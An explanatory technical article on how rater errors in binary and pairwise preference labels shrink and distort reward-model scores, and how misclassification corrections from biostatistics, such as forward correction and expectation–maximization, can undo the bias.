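# Correcting preference labels for rater errors when training reward models

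## Reward models, rater errors and the misclassification matrix

A reward model is a statistical model that gives numerical scores to a language model's answers. Developers fit it to judgements by people or other AI systems, then use its scores in place of those judgements, either to train a language model towards higher-scoring answers or to pick the best of several drafts. Training a language model on such scores is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

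Raters usually give binary labels. They compare two answers to one prompt and mark the better one, or they mark a single answer as good or bad. Raters sometimes hurry, misread or press the wrong button, and training gives the resulting wrong labels the same weight as correct ones. Biostatisticians have the same problem with diagnostic tests, which miss some infections and falsely report others. When they know how often a test errs, they can correct a regression for its errors. Reward models use the same kind of regression, so the correction should work for them too if the raters' error rates are known.

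### Fitting to preference pairs

Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and let the reward gap be Δ = r(A) − r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of this gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones up to an additive constant.

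To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters until the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. For each pair they compute the loss

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

and minimise its average over the data. If the preferred answer already leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and the pair pulls on the gap about seven times as hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality: the proper checks are accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and the behaviour that the scores produce downstream.

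Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this same loss without a separate reward model. As Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, DPO takes β·log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] as the reward of answer A, where π is the language model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a scale factor. The difference between two such rewards replaces Δ, so a wrong label affects DPO training in the same way as it affects reward model training.

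### Fitting to good/bad labels

The regression is even simpler when raters judge single answers. Under the model, an answer is good with probability σ(r(A)), and the loss is −log σ(r(A)) for an answer marked good and −log(1 − σ(r(A))) for one marked bad. Here a score of 0 has a fixed meaning, which is that good and bad verdicts are equally likely.

One production system contains both sorts of model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on a chatbot's reply. They fitted a classifier, with the loss just given, to a million replies coded 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. They ran it alongside a helpfulness model fitted to annotators' preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. As Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM*, single-answer labels are attractive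 to companies because clicks and likes arise in ordinary use, whereas a comparison requires the user to read two answers.

The hearts also show how much a recorded label can differ from what it is meant to measure. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages. Many users must have been content with a reply but left no heart, and those replies were recorded as 0s. Han and colleagues treat the heart as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. Reading the 0s as "bad answer" would give a very high rate of false negatives.

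*WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions into four ordered grades, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and fits an ordinal regression to them. The misclassification matrix described below extends to this case, with four rows and columns instead of two.

### The misclassification matrix

Suppose each answer has a true label, good or bad, and the rater sometimes records the wrong one. The false-negative rate μ is the chance that a truly good answer is marked bad, and the false-positive rate ν is the chance that a truly bad answer is marked good. Biostatisticians usually report the complements of these rates. Sensitivity (1 − μ) is the chance that a truly good answer is marked good, and specificity (1 − ν) is the chance that a truly bad answer is marked bad. The misclassification matrix contains all four probabilities, with a row for each true label and a column for each recorded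 label, good before bad. Its first row is (1 − μ, μ) and its second is (ν, 1 − ν).

To illustrate the matrix, suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers are truly good and 400 are truly bad, with μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20.

| | Marked good | Marked bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Truly bad | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The "marked good" column has two sources: good answers that the rater recognised and bad answers that slipped through. If p is the chance that an answer is truly good, the same addition in probabilities reads (1 − μ)p + ν(1 − p), and collecting the terms in p gives the central equation:

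**P(marked good) = ν + (1 − μ − ν) × p.**

For the whole batch, 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.62, which matches the 620 in the table. The equation also holds for each answer, with p = σ(r(A)). An answer with a 95% chance of being truly good has an 86.5% chance of a good mark, and one with a 5% chance of being truly good has a 23.5% chance. The probability of a good mark always lies between ν and 1 − μ, so uncorrected errors tend to compress the fitted reward gaps.

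Pan and colleagues write this equation for reward models. Duan, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes*, write it for medical data in terms of sensitivity and specificity. They assume these two rates are constant, so the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Pan and colleagues let μ and ν differ from answer to answer, which is more realistic but much harder to work with.

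Real counts look much like the invented ones. *Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome* (Luan, Pan and colleagues, 2005) uses a study that checked telephone reports of farm injuries in a Minnesota county against medical records. Of 61 people with an injury, 42 had reported it and 19 had not, so μ = 0.311. Of 981 people without one, 17 had been reported as injured, so ν = 0.017. The reported total of 59 injuries is close to the true total of 61, although 36 of the 1,042 records are wrong. A plausible overall share of "good" marks is therefore no evidence that the individual marks are right.

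With the same counts, resampling by reported label would change the error rates even though the respondents' reliability stayed the same. If an analyst keeps all 59 reported injuries but only a random tenth of the 983 reported non-injuries, to balance the sample better, about 44 of the 61 truly injured people remain. Of these, 42 are correctly labelled, so μ falls from 31% to 4%. About 113 of the uninjured remain, 17 of them wrongly labelled, so ν rises from 1.7% to 15%. Han and colleagues resampled in this way when they raised the share of hearts in their training data to 10%. Correcting such data would require the error rates of the resampled set, which would differ from those found by auditing the raw traffic.

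### Why μ + ν must stay below 1

The factor 1 − μ − ν in the central equation measures how much the label depends on whether the answer is good. When μ + ν = 1, the factor is zero, and every answer gets a good mark with probability ν whether it is good or not. For example, a rater who marks 70% of answers good without reading them has μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.7. The rows of the matrix are then identical, so it has no inverse, and p cannot be estimated from any amount of such data.

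Beyond 1 the slope turns negative, and a good mark becomes evidence that the answer is bad. In principle such labels are still informative, since one could reverse them all. The trouble is that the data cannot reveal that they need reversing. Take the rates μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20 with some set of scores, then change the sign of every score and set μ = 0.80 and ν = 0.90. An answer with p = 0.9 now has p = 0.1, and its chance of a good mark is 0.90 − 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.83, exactly what the original rates gave. Statisticians call this label switching. (The mirror-image rates are 1 − ν for μ and 1 − μ for ν; Duan and colleagues print them without the exchange, which is correct only when the two rates are equal.)

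Requiring μ + ν < 1, or equivalently that sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1, rules out the mirror image. This requirement is weak, since it means only that a truly good answer must be more likely to get a good mark than a truly bad one. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, call the assumption reasonable for medical outcomes, and it is also reasonable for most rating tasks. Pan and colleagues, however, need it to hold for every answer, which is less safe to assume. It could fail, for example, when most raters believe a confident falsehood and doubt a correct answer set beside it.

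### One flip rate for pairs

Preference pairs also have a misclassification matrix, with "first answer better" and "second answer better" as the two labels. It generally needs two error rates, because a rater may be more accurate on one label than the other. For example, a rater who favours the first answer shown will rarely err when that answer is truly better, but will err more often when the second is. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the error rates in these two cases, and let π be the share of pairs in which the first answer is truly better.

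Nishimori and colleagues prove that for the purposes of the loss a single rate suffices. Their argument turns on a symmetry that good/bad labels lack. If one exchanges the two answers of a pair, the reward gap changes sign and so does the label. The loss depends only on the product of the two, and stays the same. One may therefore exchange the answers in a random half of the pairs without altering the fit. After that shuffle the first answer is truly better in half of the pairs, and the error rate is the same for both labels:

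ε = π × ε₁ + (1 − π) × ε₂.

In their example, π = 0.8, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.5. Of 1,000 such pairs, the first answer is truly better in 800, none of which are mislabeled, and the second is better in 200, of which 100 are mislabeled. After the shuffle, the first answer is better in an average of 500 pairs, made up of 400 that kept their order and 100 that were swapped. Of the swapped pairs, 50 are mislabeled, so the error rate is 50 in 500, or 0.1. The rate is the same for the 500 pairs in which the second answer is better. If the order was random from the start, π is 0.5 and ε is the average of ε₁ and ε₂.

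The lemma equates only total losses. Shuffling a finished dataset does not make each pair equally prone to error. In an example that Nishimori and colleagues also use, the first answer always comes from a stronger language model, and the annotator favours that model regardless of quality. All the errors then fall on pairs in which the weaker model wrote the better answer. They still fall there after the shuffle, and a reward model can learn to reward the stronger model's style. Randomising the order before the rater sees the pair does more, at least against position bias. Each pair then has an equal chance of appearing either way round, and its own flip rate, averaged over the two orders, is (ε₁ + ε₂)/2. Neither procedure removes biases related to the content of the answers.

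With a single flip rate the central equation becomes

P(A recorded as preferred) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(Δ),

and the condition μ + ν < 1 becomes ε < 1/2. With ε = 0.1 and a gap of 2, the recorded preference for A falls from 88% to 80%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this model of errors for DPO. It has two layers of chance. The true preference is already a random draw, which favours A with probability σ(Δ), and the rater's error then reverses that draw with probability ε. An even split between two answers of equal quality is thus no sign of error at all.

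### Known rates and estimated rates

Ordinary logistic regression assumes that μ and ν are zero. Valle, Tucker Lima and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in logistic regression due to imperfect diagnostic test results*, reviewed 36 malaria studies that used imperfect tests and found that none accounted for the test's errors in its regression, although methods for doing so already existed. Those methods generally start from known error rates. The procedure that Luan and colleagues applied to farm injuries starts by assuming the sensitivity and specificity for each person. Heo (2026), in *Determination of Offset Values in Binary Regression Models*, takes the error probabilities from a validation sample, a subset of cases for which researchers have both the error-prone measurement and a trusted one.

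Even in medicine, error rates are known only approximately. The sensitivity of the telephone reports was estimated from 61 injured people, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.81. Those reports could at least be checked against medical records, whereas a judgement about which of two condolence letters reads better can only be checked against the judgement of another, perhaps more careful, reader. The two standard corrections, forward (which adjusts the model's predictions) and backward (which adjusts the losses), both require the error rates in the matrix. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows the error rate ε, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Pan and colleagues hold that when the rates vary from answer to answer, they generally cannot be estimated from noisy labels alone. Reward modellers therefore have to estimate the error rates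 before they can use the correction from biostatistics, and it is still unclear how much of its benefit remains when the rates are estimated rather than known.

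## What uncorrected errors do to the fitted rewards

Random errors in binary preference labels bias the recorded preference rate, because an error can only turn a label into its opposite. If careful raters would prefer A to B 98% of the time, almost every mistake turns a vote for A into a vote for B, since there are hardly any votes for B to change. The recorded rate therefore moves towards 50%, and collecting more data does not correct it. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, random error in the outcome makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them, as Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*.

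### Shrinkage and the ceiling

Suppose a developer has a very large number of labels for one pair and fits the reward gap without any correction. Write q for the recorded preference rate, which is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ). The fitted gap d is the one that reproduces this rate, so d = log(q / (1 − q)). Substituting for q gives

d = log{ [(1 − ε)e^Δ + ε] / [εe^Δ + (1 − ε)] }.

When Δ is large, the terms in e^Δ dominate and d approaches log((1 − ε)/ε). It cannot go higher because raters who err at rate ε record a preference for A at most 1 − ε of the time, however much better A is. A small change in Δ changes q by (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) times as much, and a small change in q changes d by 1/[q(1 − q)] times as much. At Δ = 0, σ(Δ) and q both equal one half, so the other terms cancel and small gaps shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2ε.

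With ε = 0.2 this factor is 0.6 and the ceiling is log 4, or 1.39.

| True gap | True preference rate | Recorded rate | Fitted gap | Fitted gap ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.573 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.789 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.799 | 1.38 | 0.23 |

Uncorrected errors shrink large gaps the most, and even rare errors have this effect. With ε = 0.02, a small gap loses only 4% of its size, but a gap of 4 falls to 3.25 and no fitted gap can exceed 3.89. Similarly, the main econometric paper on the problem, *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998), reports simulations showing that error rates as low as 2% can cause significant bias even in large samples.

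### More than a change of scale

Multiplying all the scores by a constant can't undo the damage, because large gaps shrink by a greater factor than small ones. Dividing the fitted gaps above by 0.6 restores the small ones, but it turns true gaps of 2 and 4 into 1.65 and 2.20.

When raters compare three or more answers, their errors can produce preference rates that no set of scores fits. Suppose the true reward gap is 2 between A and B and 2 between B and C, so it is 4 between A and C. With ε = 0.2, the recorded labels imply gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. But a reward model gives each answer one score, so its gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.97, not 1.32.

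Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss then produces a compromise. If raters compare each of the three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps are 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58. The model predicts a preference rate of 69% for neighbouring answers, compared with the recorded 73%, and 83% for A over C, compared with the recorded 79%. The gap of 1.58 can exceed the ceiling of 1.39 because the ceiling applies only to a gap fitted to that pair's labels alone. If raters never compare A with C directly, the fitted gap between them rises to 1.97. The fitted rewards therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected, even when the answers and raters are the same.

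How much this matters depends on the data. Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016), in *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses*, note that a straight line approximates the logistic curve well between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. That range corresponds to reward gaps of up to 2.2, over which the shrinkage factor for ε = 0.2 falls only from 0.60 to 0.48. Ignoring the errors therefore roughly rescales the rewards when the dataset consists of close calls, but it distorts the relative sizes of the reward gaps when the dataset also includes obvious choices.

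### What biostatistics and econometrics found

Neuhaus's 1999 *Biometrika* article, "Bias and efficiency loss due to misclassified responses in binary regression", studies the same bias in medical data. The recorded outcomes still follow the usual kind of regression, but with a different link function, which connects the probability to the score. An analyst who keeps the ordinary link gets estimates that are too close to zero. McKeown and Jewell (2010) build on Neuhaus's approach in *Misclassification of current status data*.

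McKeown and Jewell fitted both versions to data on human papillomavirus in 827 young women, assuming the test had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.90. The uncorrected coefficient was 69% of the corrected one for past sexually transmitted disease, 65% for age and 54% for smoking, although the smoking effect was too imprecise for its ratio to be very informative. For comparison, 1 − μ − ν is 0.63.

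In econometrics, Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, credit Hausman and colleagues with showing that marginal effects shrink in proportion to the sum of the two error rates. A marginal effect is the change in the probability of a label when some characteristic changes. The result follows from the central equation, which multiplies the true probability by 1 − μ − ν. In the running example, raising the true gap from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the true preference rate and 23 to the recorded one, and raising it from 2 to 4 adds 10 and 6, a ratio of 0.6 in both cases.

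Rewards, however, are log-odds, and log-odds do not shrink uniformly. Meyer and Mittag give a similar warning about probit models, which are closely related to logistic regression. Errors can change the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients, even though the marginal effects are proportional to the true ones. They add that this proportionality fails when errors are correlated with the characteristics under study.

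Duffy, Warwick and colleagues (2004), in *A simple model for potential use with a misclassified binary outcome*, offered epidemiologists a closed-form correction that they could apply to a finished logistic regression. The idea is to work out how much the errors have flattened the curve and to multiply the coefficient accordingly. Taking the slope of the central equation at the overall recorded rate q gives a multiplier of

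(1 − μ − ν) q(1 − q) / [(q − ν)(1 − μ − q)].

For preference pairs with q = 1/2 and μ = ν = ε, this reduces to 1/(1 − 2ε), which undoes the shrinkage of small reward gaps.

The correction proved useful in genetics. Tsoi, Stuart and colleagues (2017), in *Large scale meta-analysis characterizes genetic architecture for common psoriasis associated variants*, combined seven datasets with survey answers from customers of 23andMe, a personal genetics company, 16,120 of whom said they had psoriasis. Known risk variants were less common in this group than in patients diagnosed by dermatologists, and from the difference the researchers estimated that only 36% of the self-reported cases were real. The false-positive rate was only 3.9%, but psoriasis is so rare that the false positives still outnumbered the true cases. With these figures, and assuming no false negatives, the multiplier above is about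 2.8. After Duffy's correction, the effects in the 23andMe data no longer differed significantly from those in the other seven datasets.

A single multiplier works for the study's variants because each has a tiny effect. The new variants had odds ratios between 1.08 and 1.28, which correspond to log-odds gaps below 0.25, where the curve is nearly straight. Reward gaps of 2 or 4 lie far outside that range, so a reward model needs a correction inside the loss, not one applied after fitting.

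The psoriasis study also shows the loss of efficiency in Neuhaus's title. With correct diagnoses, the 23andMe sample would have been worth 22,715 people in a study with equal numbers of patients and controls. After the correction it was worth 7,950. For preference pairs one can compute the loss exactly. Even if the analyst knows ε, a noisy label carries only the fraction

(1 − 2ε)² σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / [q(1 − q)]

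of the information in an error-free one. With ε = 0.2, matching one clean label takes 2.8 noisy labels near a gap of zero, 5.2 at a gap of 2 and 26 at a gap of 4. A correction can undo the bias, but it can't bring back this information.

In small samples, the uncorrected estimate may be better despite its bias. Luan and colleagues simulated farm injuries among 1,000 people and estimated the effect of sex on injury. The mean squared error, which includes both bias and random variation, was 0.05 without correction and 0.13 with it, even though the correction used the right error model.

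### Good/bad labels and the moved threshold

In preference pairs the errors pull every gap towards zero. Good/bad labels have two error rates, and when these differ, the scores shrink towards some other point. Take μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20, as in the earlier table of 1,000 answers. An answer that is equally likely to be good or bad now receives a good mark 55% of the time, and its fitted score is 0.20 instead of 0. A fitted score of 0 belongs to an answer whose true chance of being good is

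(1/2 − ν) / (1 − μ − ν) = 0.43.

A developer who releases every answer with a positive score would therefore release some answers that are more likely to be bad than good. The scores shrink towards ν/(μ + ν), the probability that errors leave unchanged, which is 0.67 here, so answers below that point look better than they are and answers above it look worse. In the papillomavirus data of McKeown and Jewell, that point was 0.27 because the test's false-negative rate was higher than its false-positive rate.

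The threshold can also disappear. *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions ...* (Nagelkerke and Fidler, 2015) studies errors in one direction only, as when surveys miss people who don't know they have high blood pressure. If a fraction μ of true positives are missed, the recorded probability cannot exceed 1 − μ. The heart emojis that Han and colleagues used are an example. Suppose, for illustration, that satisfied users leave a heart 10% of the time and dissatisfied users never do. No reply can then have more than a 10% chance of a heart, so every fitted score is at most about −2.2, even for replies that please everyone.

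One-sided errors also distort the reward gaps between good answers far more than those between bad ones. Under the same assumption, replies that satisfy 50% and 90% of users have a true gap of 2.20 but a fitted gap of 0.63. For replies that satisfy 1% and 5%, the true gap is 1.65 and the fitted gap is 1.61. The small distortion at low rates explains why Tsoi and colleagues could assume that no psoriasis patient had denied the disease, and why their estimates hardly changed when they lowered the sensitivity to as little as 0.5. A reward model trained on hearts would be good at distinguishing terrible replies from poor ones, but much worse at distinguishing good replies from excellent ones.

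### What happens to the order

In all these examples, a higher true probability still leads to a higher recorded probability. For good/bad labels, this guarantees that the ranking of the answers is preserved if the error rates are constant and the model is flexible enough to fit any probability, because the errors change every answer's score by the same increasing function. Given enough data, a developer who only wants the best of several drafts would then gain nothing from a correction. The size of the gaps between rewards matters more when training weighs reward against another quantity, as policy training usually does.

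Some statisticians have concluded that label errors are fairly harmless. Nagelkerke and Fidler cite a 1966 paper by Lachenbruch, which found that mislabeling shrinks all of a classifier's coefficients by roughly the same factor and concluded that the classifier may remain useful. They reply that this is little help to a doctor who needs the actual probability that a cancer has spread. Hausman describes estimators that use only the ranking of the outcomes and so remain consistent without any model of the errors, as long as cases with higher true values tend to have higher recorded ones. In machine learning, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model need only rank answers reliably. It proves that a model that reproduces the order in noisy annotations closely enough will, with high probability, also agree with the true order.

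For preference pairs the guarantee is weaker than it looks. With ε < 1/2, the better answer of each pair still wins more than half of the recorded comparisons. But a model that gives each answer one score can't fit every set of preference rates, as the example of A, B and C showed, and the compromise can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than B by 1.5, so that the true scores are 0 for C, 2 for B, 3.5 for D and 4 for A. Raters compare A with C, B with C, and D with B, many times each, with ε = 0.2. With C fixed at 0, the fitted scores are 1.32 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.99 + 0.80 = 1.79 for D. D now ranks above A, and more data on these three pairs won't change that, because the errors shrink the one large gap between A and C to a third of its true size but shrink the two smaller gaps that make up D's score only to about half of theirs.

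Such reversals can't happen if raters compare every answer with every other equally often, because the fitted ranking then follows each answer's overall share of wins. Preference datasets rarely have this design. Many contain only one pair per prompt, so the model has to connect the pairs through features that the answers share.

Constant error rates are also essential. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors that push judgements on some prompts in a consistent direction, and a large enough push can reverse the fitted preference within a pair.

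Finite data can also cause wrong rankings. For a pair with a true gap of 0.5 and 25 independent ratings, the majority picks the worse answer about 10% of the time without rater errors and about 23% of the time with ε = 0.2. Stretching the fitted gap afterwards can't correct the ranking because it doesn't change the gap's sign. *Genome wide association studies in presence of misclassified binary responses* found the same problem in simulated gene studies. Ignoring the errors when 5% of responses were misclassified worsened estimates of both the size and the direction of genetic effects, and the estimates were worse still at 10%.

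### Experiments with reward models

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels broadly match the algebra. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped varying shares of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on the altered data.

With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, while their predicted preference probabilities moved closer to 0.5. Shen and colleagues' description of the datasets as extremely noise invariant needs qualifying, because guessing already scores 50%, which makes a percentage of peak accuracy look high. If a model's peak accuracy were 65%, keeping 79% of it would leave an accuracy of 51%.

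In their results on the UltraFeedback dataset, flipping 30% of the labels surprisingly reduced the calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, from 0.183 to 0.086. Presumably the model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and the smaller reward gaps offset this. Restoring such a model's gaps to their former size could make its probabilities worse.

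Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the shrinkage more directly by swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The average reward gap halved at a swap rate of 16% in a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% in one with 2 billion. The formula for d predicts halving at 25% for small gaps, 20% for a gap of 2 and 10% for a gap of 4. The smaller model's rate falls within this range, but the larger model's is higher than the formula predicts for a gap of any size. The formula describes a model that fits the recorded rates exactly, which a network trained on a limited set of single labels may not do.

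Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although the reward model's preference flipped on 11% of pairs, so most of the flips must have cancelled out. Wu also found that the correlation between answer length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, at which point the labels contained no information about quality.

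## Forward correction: building the errors into the likelihood

A developer who knows the error rates can avoid the shrinkage by using forward correction. This method converts the model's prediction of the true label into a prediction of what the rater will record, then computes the loss against the recorded label. The ordinary loss skips the conversion, as if raters never erred. Forward correction leaves the recorded labels unchanged. With it, a reward model can predict a true preference rate of 98% for an answer that wins only 79% of the recorded comparisons, without being penalized for the difference.

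For good/bad labels, with p = σ(r(A)) as before, the corrected loss is

−log[(1 − μ)p + ν(1 − p)] if the rater marked the answer good, and

−log[μp + (1 − ν)(1 − p)] if the rater marked it bad.

For a preference pair, let Δ be the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser. The corrected loss is

**−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].**

The two terms in the bracket are the probabilities of the two ways the record could have arisen. Either the recorded winner was truly preferred and the rater recorded this correctly, or the other answer was preferred and the rater reversed it. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss. When ε = 0.2, the bracket lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the loss for a pair lies between 0.22 and 1.61 however large the gap is, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

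Statisticians have used this likelihood for decades. In 1988, Copas proposed a simple model for binary data in which a few responses are misrecorded, with methods for robust estimation and for diagnosing suspect cases. Chatterjee and colleagues cite eleven earlier works, dating back to 1987, for the version with two error rates.

### A training step

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the current scores put answer A 2 points above answer B. The predicted chance that A is truly preferred is σ(2) = 0.88. Applying the misclassification matrix gives a 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73 chance that the rater records a preference for A, and a 0.27 chance for B. If the rater recorded A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.32, and its gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.09 and acts to widen the gap. If the rater recorded B, the loss is 1.30, and the gradient has magnitude 0.23 and acts to narrow the gap. Training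 backpropagates the gradient through the matrix and the logistic function to update the network's parameters, but keeps the matrix fixed.

If the true gap is indeed 2, raters record A 73% of the time. Weighted by how often they occur, the upward pulls come to 0.73 × 0.086 = 0.063 and the downward pulls to 0.27 × 0.232 = 0.063. These cancel, so the gap stays at 2. Under the ordinary loss, the pulls are 0.12 upward and 0.88 downward. The same weighting gives 0.09 and 0.24, so the gap shrinks until it reaches 0.99.

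Good/bad labels work in the same way. Let m be the chance of a good mark that the central equation predicts, and code the recorded label as 1 for good and 0 for bad. In the equations of Chatterjee and colleagues, each answer moves its score in proportion to

(1 − μ − ν) × p(1 − p) / [m(1 − m)] × (recorded label − m).

The last factor removes the bias by comparing the label with m instead of p. Any answers that also have trusted labels enter the total with the ordinary loss.

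Once training ends, the developer discards the matrix and uses the scores directly, because the aim is to reward good answers, not answers that raters will mark as good. When checking the model, however, the developer should compare held-out labels with the converted predictions, because those labels contain errors too. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, monitored their image and text classifiers this way, with the corrected loss on noisy validation data.

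### An early reward model with the same correction

One of the first deep reward models already included a forward correction, though not under that name. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons but assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. The chance of a recorded preference for the first clip is then

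0.9 × σ(Δ) + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(Δ),

which is the central equation for pairs with ε = 0.05. The flip rate is half the share of random answers because a coin toss agrees with the true preference half the time.

Christiano and colleagues explain that a rater's chance of error stays constant even when the difference in reward is extreme. The plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for such errors, since it predicts that people almost never choose the worse clip when the gap is large. With ε = 0.05, an uncorrected fit to one pair could never show a gap above log 19, or 2.94. The correction was one of several modifications that had helped in early experiments. They assumed the same 10% for every task and every rater.

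### The expectation–maximization version

Biostatisticians often compute the corrected fit differently, using an expectation–maximization algorithm that needs only software for ordinary logistic regression. The algorithm alternates between estimating the missing true labels and refitting the model. Magder and Hughes published it in 1997, and Luan and colleagues used it on their farm injury data. For good/bad labels, it has three steps.

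1. Use Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that each answer is truly good, given its current p and its mark. For an answer marked good, this is (1 − μ)p / [(1 − μ)p + ν(1 − p)]. For an answer marked bad, it is μp / [μp + (1 − ν)(1 − p)].
2. Enter every answer in the data twice, once as good, with that probability as its weight, and once as bad, with the remaining weight. Fit an ordinary weighted logistic regression.
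3. Repeat both steps with the new values of p until they stop changing.

With μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20, a bad mark on an answer with p = 0.5 lowers the probability that it is good to 0.11. On an answer with p = 0.95, the same mark lowers it only to 0.70, so the mark is probably wrong. In the earlier heart emoji example, a heart raises any p to 1, but a missing heart lowers a p of 0.5 only to 0.47. An uncorrected classifier would treat the missing heart as a full negative label.

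For pairs, the probability that the recorded preference is right is

w = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) / [(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

For the earlier pair with a true gap of 2, the algorithm starts from the recorded rate of 0.73 and gives 0.78, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.84 in its first four rounds, approaching the true rate of 0.88. Near the end, each round closes about 19% of the remaining distance. This is also the fraction of a clean label's information that a noisy label carries at this gap. The two fractions match because the algorithm converges more slowly when the errors destroy more information.

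A neural network can be trained without alternating between the two steps. In the second step, a pair with weight w on the recorded preference changes the gap Δ in proportion to w − σ(Δ). Differentiating the corrected loss gives the same expression, so gradient descent on that loss recomputes the weights at every step without storing them. The difference w − σ(Δ) is the amount by which the pair's label changes the probability that the recorded winner is truly better.

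A Bayesian variant draws the true labels at random instead of splitting them into fractions. Paulino, Soares and Neuhaus (2003) applied it to papillomavirus tests of 104 young women in *Binomial Regression with Misclassification*. Their algorithm draws the number of false positives and false negatives in each group of women, then draws new error rates and regression coefficients given those numbers, and repeats this many times. In the largest group with a new sexual partner, 29 of 40 women tested positive. At the average estimated rates, about one of the 29 positives was false and about one of the 11 negatives was a missed infection. Because the algorithm redraws the error rates μ and ν instead of fixing them, the uncertainty about them carries through to the coefficients.

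The correction increases variance in all these versions, but it can make confidence intervals more reliable. Luan and colleagues simulated samples of 3,687 people and found that the uncorrected 95% confidence interval for the effect of age contained the true value in only 67% of simulations, while the corrected interval contained it in 86%.

### Why the minimiser is the right one

Patrini and colleagues prove that, with a known and invertible matrix, the forward-corrected loss on noisy labels has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean labels. The idea is easiest to see for one pair. Averaged over many labels, a log loss is smallest when the predicted rate of each label equals its actual rate, so the fitted gap must satisfy

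ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(fitted gap) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(true gap).

Since 1 − 2ε is not zero, the two gaps are equal.

The general proof covers any number of classes and any "proper composite" loss. Such a loss combines an invertible function that turns scores into probabilities with a penalty that is smallest on average when those probabilities are the true ones. The log loss with the logistic function is one example. Multiplying the probabilities by an invertible matrix gives another invertible function of the scores, so the corrected loss is also proper composite. Minimising it on noisy data reproduces the noisy label probabilities, and inverting the matrix turns these into the clean ones. Fitting doesn't require computing the inverse, because it directly finds the scores that give the clean probabilities.

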